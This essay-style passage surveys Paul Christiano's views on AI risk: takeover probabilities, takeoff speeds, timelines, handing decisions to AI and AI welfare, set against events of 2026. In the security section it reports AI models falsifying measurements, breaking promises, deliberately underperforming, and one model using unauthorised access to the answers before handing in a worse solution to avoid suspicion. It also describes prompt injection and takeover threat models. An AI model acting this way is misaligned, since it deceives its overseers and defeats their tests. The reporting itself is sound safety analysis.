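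It was that low because he saw several ways for things to turn out fine. There might be no serious problem, people might cope with it as it arose, or they might refuse to build systems that would destroy what they valued. He also gave at least a one-in-three chance that researchers would solve alignment on paper in advance, with no further engineering needed. If there were four independent safeguards and each failed half the time, all four would fail together about 6% of the time. Christiano noted that the actual safeguards are not independent, since a society incompetent enough to fail at one is more likely to fail at the others, though strength in one area can also make up for weakness in another.

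In 2021 he told Filan that the expected loss was 10 or 20%, which already allowed for the chance that alignment succeeds. If alignment failed completely, he expected the loss to be close to total.

By 2023 he was giving probabilities of particular events. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* charts his estimate of a 22% chance of an AI takeover, made up of 15% for a takeover by systems that humans build and 7% for one by smarter systems that those systems go on to build. A 15% chance of losing nearly everything is about the same as the expected loss he gave two years earlier, so his view of alignment had barely moved. He also put a 46% chance on humanity irreversibly messing up its future, from any cause, within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He warned readers to treat all these numbers as having half a significant figure.

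Christiano's latest estimate, which Constantin reported in 2026, puts the risk of an AI takeover next year at about 10%. This is the probability of an event, whereas the 10% from 2019 was a share of the future's whole expected value. The new estimate is much more alarming than the 22% for a takeover at any time, although part of the difference must come from how close he now thinks powerful AI is.

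### Working on a problem of unknown difficulty

Christiano thought there was a good chance that alignment was neither so easy that it would be solved without early technical work nor so hard that only policy could help. Some people opposed early work because they thought one of these might be true. Christiano argued that the work would also show which case was true. If alignment needs a drastic political response, governments should learn that as soon as possible, and they will be more willing to act once researchers have tried the obvious approaches and can explain why they failed.

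In 2019 he roughly estimated the value of one more researcher. If a thousand people working for 20 years could halve a 10% loss in the future's expected value, each would save about one part in 20,000 of that value. He thought this was a good deal, mainly because so few people were working on the problem.

Christiano advised people who could not decide between his view and MIRI's to choose work they were unusually well suited to, and to consider which work would teach them the most and give them skills they could use elsewhere. He was glad that MIRI was doing its research, but guessed that work aimed directly at the open questions about amplification and debate would be several times more effective at answering them, though probably less than five times.

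Christiano suggested several ways to work on those open questions. Training AI systems with either scheme at scale would take a lot of engineering, and OpenAI's safety team was hiring software engineers who were willing to spend some months learning machine learning. Computer scientists with no interest in machine learning could study how to split a task into pieces and recombine the results. Philosophers could study when debate leads to the truth, which he said was not really a question about computers. Others could run experiments with people and work out how to collect human judgements cheaply enough to train on. He said machine-learning researchers were not very good at this.

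Christiano thought that where safety researchers should work depended on the task. A safety team can develop the technical understanding needed to build aligned AI anywhere with reasonably good machine-learning research. It also has to make sure that a particular AI project uses this understanding, which requires alignment researchers to be among the people building the most powerful systems. Christiano did not think anyone had to guess years ahead which company would build those systems. He hoped that safety researchers would move to wherever the danger was greatest as it approached, and that companies would by then be keen to have them.

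### Security

Listeners had asked whether people worried about AI should go into computer security. Christiano did not think conventional security, such as protecting web servers, was especially important for alignment. He reasoned that if people can build AI systems that represent their interests, those systems can help defend them, and that without such systems people could lose a conflict in plenty of other ways.

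He was much keener on the security of AI systems themselves, because he expected most alignment problems to appear first as security problems. For example, an assistant that spends money for its owner might have a slightly wrong idea of what the owner wants. If nobody exploited the mistake, the assistant might waste only a little money. But thousands of people would like it to send them money, and they will look for situations in which the mistake makes it do so. Similarly, people could exploit an assistant that has an almost correct idea of what counts as leaking private information. A rare input that would take years to turn up by chance may turn up quickly once somebody is searching for it.

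Attackers now exploit AI assistants in this way. In prompt injection, for example, they hide instructions in a web page or email, and an assistant that reads them may follow them instead of its owner's wishes. But many of the clearest signs of bad aims have appeared without an attacker. The safety laboratory Apollo Research tested GPT-5 before its release, and *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes how the model submitted falsified measurements to auditors, broke explicit promises and deliberately underperformed to avoid losing abilities, though it did so less often than o3. Højmark and colleagues mention another case, in which a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task and then handed in a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

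No attacker was involved in either case. Testers do play some of an attacker's role when they build situations that tempt a model to misbehave, and nobody has counted enough failures to say where most of them first appeared. Still, Christiano's prediction fits assistants with slightly wrong preferences better than it fits models that deceive their developers. Developers and their testers have often been the first to catch that deception.

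## Takeoff speed, timelines and the handing of decisions to AI

Developers can learn from failures like these only if they have time to act on them. That time depends partly on the length of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from having large economic effects to doing everything people can do. In 2018, many people who worried about alignment expected a sudden acceleration lasting days, weeks or months. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that a takeoff of about two years sounded plausible. He called this slow, though he admitted that most people would call it fast.

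Both camps agreed that progress would speed up dramatically once AI matched humans, but they disagreed about what the world would be like just before then. In the fast-takeoff view, human-level AI arrives in a world much like that of 2018, and its owner can do more or less as they like. Christiano expected weaker systems to have already transformed the economy and created catastrophic risks of their own, so human-level AI would give its owner a smaller advantage.

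His February 2018 essay on takeoff speeds turned this into a test. It predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% growth a year, output doubles in about 23 years, whereas doubling in four years requires average growth of 19%. Growth can vary within the four years. Rates of 4%, 5%, 20% and 60% in successive years would slightly more than double output and pass the test, though the first two years would have looked ordinary. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, later said the essay seemed to have been pretty influential in making people more sceptical of a fast takeoff.

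### Worse versions first

Christiano's basic argument was that, historically, people have usually been able to build a bad version of something before they could build a good one. Slow computers came before fast ones, and weak, unreliable explosives came before powerful ones. He thought this pattern was most reliable for things people are trying hard to improve. The number of books in the world once jumped because nobody was trying to increase it and books suddenly became an efficient way of doing something. He expected no such jump in the speed at which information travels, which people did care about. Developers care enormously about how useful their AI is, so he expected its usefulness to increase without a sudden jump. Nuclear weapons were the strongest exception he could think of, but there had been much better reasons to expect a jump there than anyone had offered for AI.

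Human evolution is the usual counterexample. Chimpanzees are closely related to humans but have built no civilisation, so a modest change in brains seems to have produced an enormous change in what a species could do. Christiano replied that evolution selected apes for their success as apes, not for civilisation, and that the ability to accumulate knowledge over generations was a by-product. If evolution had selected for civilisation, he argued, less intelligent animals would have built a cruder one earlier. He doubted that monkeys fail to reach space only because they lack intelligence, and attributed much of the failure to how they imitate one another and how often they forget what others have learned.

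He also thought that AI might do science with much less computing power than a human brain has. A program with far less computing power than an insect's brain plays chess much better than people do, although chess once seemed to demand all of a person's intelligence. People play chess using faculties that evolved for handling objects and dealing with each other. Science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but nobody knew how much better, so a mind the size of a crow's, designed for research, might do it far better than people. Christiano thought it safe to say that technological progress would become extremely fast while AI was still a tenth the size of a human brain, and plausible that this would happen at a hundredth or a thousandth of the size.

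Christiano sketched takeoff by comparing AI to animals, on a scale that runs from insects through small fish, lizards, rats, crows and primates to humans, with each step roughly a factor of ten. One year AI might manage simple learning and movement. A year later it might learn as well as a crow, and companies would rush to use it in factories, warehouses, lorries and building sites, work he put at 10% to 25% of the American economy. A year after that it might take over science. He also suggested that the cost of AI might halve every six to twelve months. At that rate a tenfold step takes between 20 months and a little over three years, so his schedule also requires bigger budgets, or AI that can do research while well short of human size.

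### The case for a sudden jump

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the record of an online exchange, Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage. He agreed that a slightly weaker AI would precede any powerful one, but denied that the weaker AI must have nearly as much effect. He gave the example of the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, which an hour earlier had almost done so. He also argued that an AI able to hide 95% of its activity would do nothing suspicious, because its operators would catch it if it did, whereas an AI able to hide everything would act. He asked where to find the earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value.

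Yudkowsky also drew a different lesson from chimpanzees. He argued that, whatever natural selection favoured, it turned minds that could not do nuclear physics into minds that could, and must have done so by changing a fairly small number of genes. Some small changes to a design therefore add many abilities at once, and AI developers might find one. He thought regulation would stop weaker AI from changing the economy much, since designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if it must still wait for officials to approve it. He expected economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until a superintelligence killed everyone.

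His examples show that a steady series of inventions can have uneven effects, which is all he claimed, but they don't show how likely this is for AI. The point about slow adoption weakens the essay most, because the essay measures takeoff by world output, and a technology can become very powerful before it affects world output.

Christiano was more worried that smooth progress could still be fast. Suppose that every three months the latest AI matched an animal with a brain twice as large. Only a few months would then separate barely useful systems from ones that gave their owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for the owner to impose its will on the rest of the world. Going from a crow to a human, a factor of 100 in brain size, would take about 20 months, and a developer might need to keep its work secret for only the last nine or so. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff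 Speeds* describes Tom Davidson's model of smooth but fast progress. In it, about three years pass between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, and significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. The review compares this to Mount Everest, whose slope is also continuous but too steep for anyone to want to ski down.

Christiano put the chance that an AI developer could gain a decisive strategic advantage at between a quarter and a third, where others might say two thirds. He pointed out that neither side is confident, so both should favour policies that would work either way. After his debate with Yudkowsky, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

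### Less room for the leader

A developer with a huge lead could take its time and use its AI only for a few tasks that it knew how to make safe. Christiano thought the leader would have little of this freedom under a slow takeoff. Its human-level AI would enter a "soup of a bunch of very powerful systems" and could not seize every badly defended computer on the internet, because much dumber AIs would already have done so.

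A slow takeoff makes alignment harder in one respect, because people will want to use AI for every kind of work, and aligned systems will have to compete with unaligned ones at all of it. But it also gives developers a chance to learn. It is like pressing a new button every day, where a mistake ruins only that day "until you push the button the 60th time", rather than pressing one button that either destroys the world or doesn't. Research done beforehand still helps if it complements the work people do during the takeoff. Christiano thought this early research would be a little more valuable in a fast takeoff, when there would be no time to do it later, but probably not more than twice as valuable.

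Christiano found it hard to believe that a small group could pull ahead in secret. AI capable of taking over the world would be worth about $100 trillion, so very large organisations would compete to build it. A company the size of Google could conceivably win, but unless it hid its work very well, investors would bid up its shares and governments would intervene.

Agreements would also have to change, because a few firms that supply armies, police forces and private industry need rules that everyone can accept for years, rather than the one deal that two rivals racing for a single prize would need. Christiano wanted all developers to meet the same safety standard, so that nobody could gain by being less careful. Firms might agree on this informally, or governments might impose it by law or treaty. In every case, developers would have to prove that they were complying without revealing their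 research.

Hiring honest people does not solve this. Christiano could judge a colleague's integrity, but an official in the Chinese defence establishment could not judge an American firm's, and would suspect that its compliance was a cover. That official would need to see how the firm worked. Christiano suggested that firms prepare early, for example by bringing in executives, board members or monitors whom outsiders already trust. He knew of no private organisation that had set itself up in advance to be easy to check.

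Christiano roughly guessed that if agreements failed and only 10% of powerful AI systems were aligned, people would get 10% of the value they would have had if all were aligned. He expected rival systems, like human groups, to usually bargain over shares instead of fighting. He thought the main danger was that AI might become good at war before diplomacy.

### Timelines

In 2018 Christiano gave a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within 10 years and a 35% chance within 20. He expected life to become extremely strange a few years before human labour became obsolete, and thought people might make an irreversible mistake one or two years before that point. His timelines were far shorter than those of the world at large but near the middle among the people whose thinking he most respected. He did not think he had done the kind of analysis that others should defer to.

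Christiano thought that people choosing what to work on should give extra weight to the possibility that AI arrives early. If it takes 50 years, others will rediscover whatever a researcher finds today. Work that puts the field a year ahead now might leave it 11 months ahead after five years, and eight months ahead after ten. If AI takes only ten years, the world has been paying too little attention, and each early researcher's work matters much more. He considered this a much stronger argument than the similar one for preparing for a fast takeoff.

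In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* (2023), Patel gave Christiano's timelines as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. The earlier figures, for 2028 and 2038, are similar but forecast a different event, so comparing the two pairs doesn't show how far his expectations had moved.

### Handing over decisions

However long takeoff lasts, it ends with machines able to make most decisions. Christiano wanted people to reach that point gradually. They would train the first systems themselves, those systems would help train the next, and people would contribute less as the process sped up. Judgements would still be based on what a person would have said, since nothing else could determine what counts as right. In his 2042 example, people can stop giving input because they have a system they robustly trust to judge as they would, faster and at lower cost. That system then helps train its 2043 successor,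 which helps train the next, rather than running the world permanently.

The connection between decisions and human judgment becomes less direct every year. By 2060, a decision would depend on a machine's prediction of what people would have said about things they had never seen, and that prediction would be shaped by 18 years of other machines' training.

In a 2023 conversation with Patel, Christiano distinguished delegating work to AI from handing over the future. He was willing to imagine AI systems running companies and even fighting wars on people's behalf, while people put their savings into an index fund. But he did not want technology to set the schedule on which humanity had to choose its successors, and he doubted that he would be happy to see machines replace people even after a hundred years. He also did not want an AI company to make that choice. He said developers should not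 be building an AI if they could cope with it only by handing it the world.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AI should make most high-stakes decisions once there is strong evidence that it is aligned, coherent and reliable at lesser tasks such as running a company. Such AI could be wiser and quicker than people, who might ignore moral truths they disliked. One proposed route is to give political rights to digital minds, which could be so numerous that they would end up making nearly every decision.

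### Sympathetic machines

In the 2018 interview, Christiano worried that developers could train an AI to be charming regardless of what it wants. He imagined a world full of systems that want "random garbage" but plead eloquently that people are killing them after use and imposing alien values on them. He expected the public to worry more about being bigoted than about what the systems would do with their freedom.

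Christiano warned that automated companies might amass resources no human controlled. He thought the state was unlikely to seize those resources, though people often told him it could, since machines have no legal right to own things. He thought the machines would argue well for their property and be the most effective lobbyists around. Corporations already have rights, but people ultimately control them, and a corporation can't speak movingly on its own behalf.

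Wiblin said he could care about the welfare of AI systems without wanting them to control resources, just as he wanted pigs to live well without giving them a share of GDP to manage. Christiano agreed and said he also cared about their welfare. He doubted that public debate would keep the two questions separate, since most people think any being that deserves moral concern also deserves liberty. He held these opinions loosely, describing them as 40% views rather than 80% ones. By 2023 he thought there was a significant chance that mistreating AI systems would eventually be "a really big deal", and that companies should not build such systems as tools to make money.

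Christiano thought the most important open problem in moral philosophy was whether it would be bad for unaligned AI systems to inherit the world. Some machine-learning researchers think that sophisticated AI should pursue its own ends, and that it would improve on humans as humans improved on bacteria. Alignment researchers tend to dismiss this view. Christiano thought both groups underrated the difficulty of the question. He did not want to hand the world to unaligned systems, since the decision would be hard to reverse and a future half as good as a human one would be half as bad as extinction. But he argued that at least one kind of unaligned AI would be acceptable.

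In this thought experiment, many civilisations have evolved on Earth-like planets and ended up with different values. Each can simulate other such planets, and agrees to hand its own world to a simulated species provided that the species would have done the same in its place. The civilisations that follow this policy in effect swap worlds, so the same mix of values still controls the same number of worlds, and none of them has had to risk building an AI whose aims nobody shares. The condition is essential because civilisations that handed their worlds to any species at all would gradually be replaced by ones that never handed theirs over.

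Christiano called this scheme weird and said that nobody could run it, since nobody can reproduce the conditions of evolution exactly. The idea is useful because it makes it harder to dismiss every kind of unaligned AI. If one kind would be acceptable, others might be too, and knowing which ones would give people a fallback if alignment failed.

### The forecasts in late 2026

Progress has been about as fast as Christiano feared. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of task AI can handle, mostly in software, is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR defines this length as the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer and harder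 tasks. This rate is not far from the three-month doubling in brain size that made Christiano most sympathetic to a fast takeoff, though task length and brain size are different measures.

He was less accurate about the order of events. In his sketch, capable robots came a year before AI that could take over science. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, November 2026) instead describes how Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026. This conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation had been open since the late 1970s. Robots are still slower than people at simple tasks such as folding laundry. This fits the chess argument well, since research mathematics turned out to be easier to automate than simple physical tasks. But it undermines the warning sign Christiano suggested, AI with the broad abilities of a lizard or a mouse. That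 two rivals published the same result on the same day also suggests that the leader has little time before competitors catch up, as he predicted.

The economy has changed much less than Christiano expected. American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to Axios (November 2026) in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, a pace at which it would double in 16 to 17 years. Furman (November 2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3% so far, and called signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". AI is settling famous conjectures while the economy grows at a fairly ordinary rate, which is closer to what Yudkowsky described. Christiano's four-year test is still open, because a steep enough rise over the next few years would pass it.

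In 2018 Christiano said that about two thirds of GDP was income from work, and that this share would fall to roughly zero if AI made labour obsolete. He therefore advised people to save and to own capital, such as shares in chip companies. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026) put employees' pay and benefits at 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Christiano's two thirds was a rough figure, so the gap between it and 49.6% means little, and labour's share can fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

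Christiano's forecasts for the end of human labour run to October 2028 and October 2038, so it is too early to judge them, and a single outcome will not show whether 15% was a reasonable probability. It is also too early to judge his odds on a decisive strategic advantage, or his fear that AI systems will persuade people to give them property.

The handover of decisions to AI has begun in AI research. Anthropic (September 2026), in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Some of this work is on alignment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten measurable faults,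 such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

Those faults were easy to measure, so the agents could tell when they were succeeding. Christiano's plan also needs AI that can judge work that has no such measure. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked models to pick the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for people. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, November 2026) repeated the test with newer models. Two scored near chance and one scored below it.
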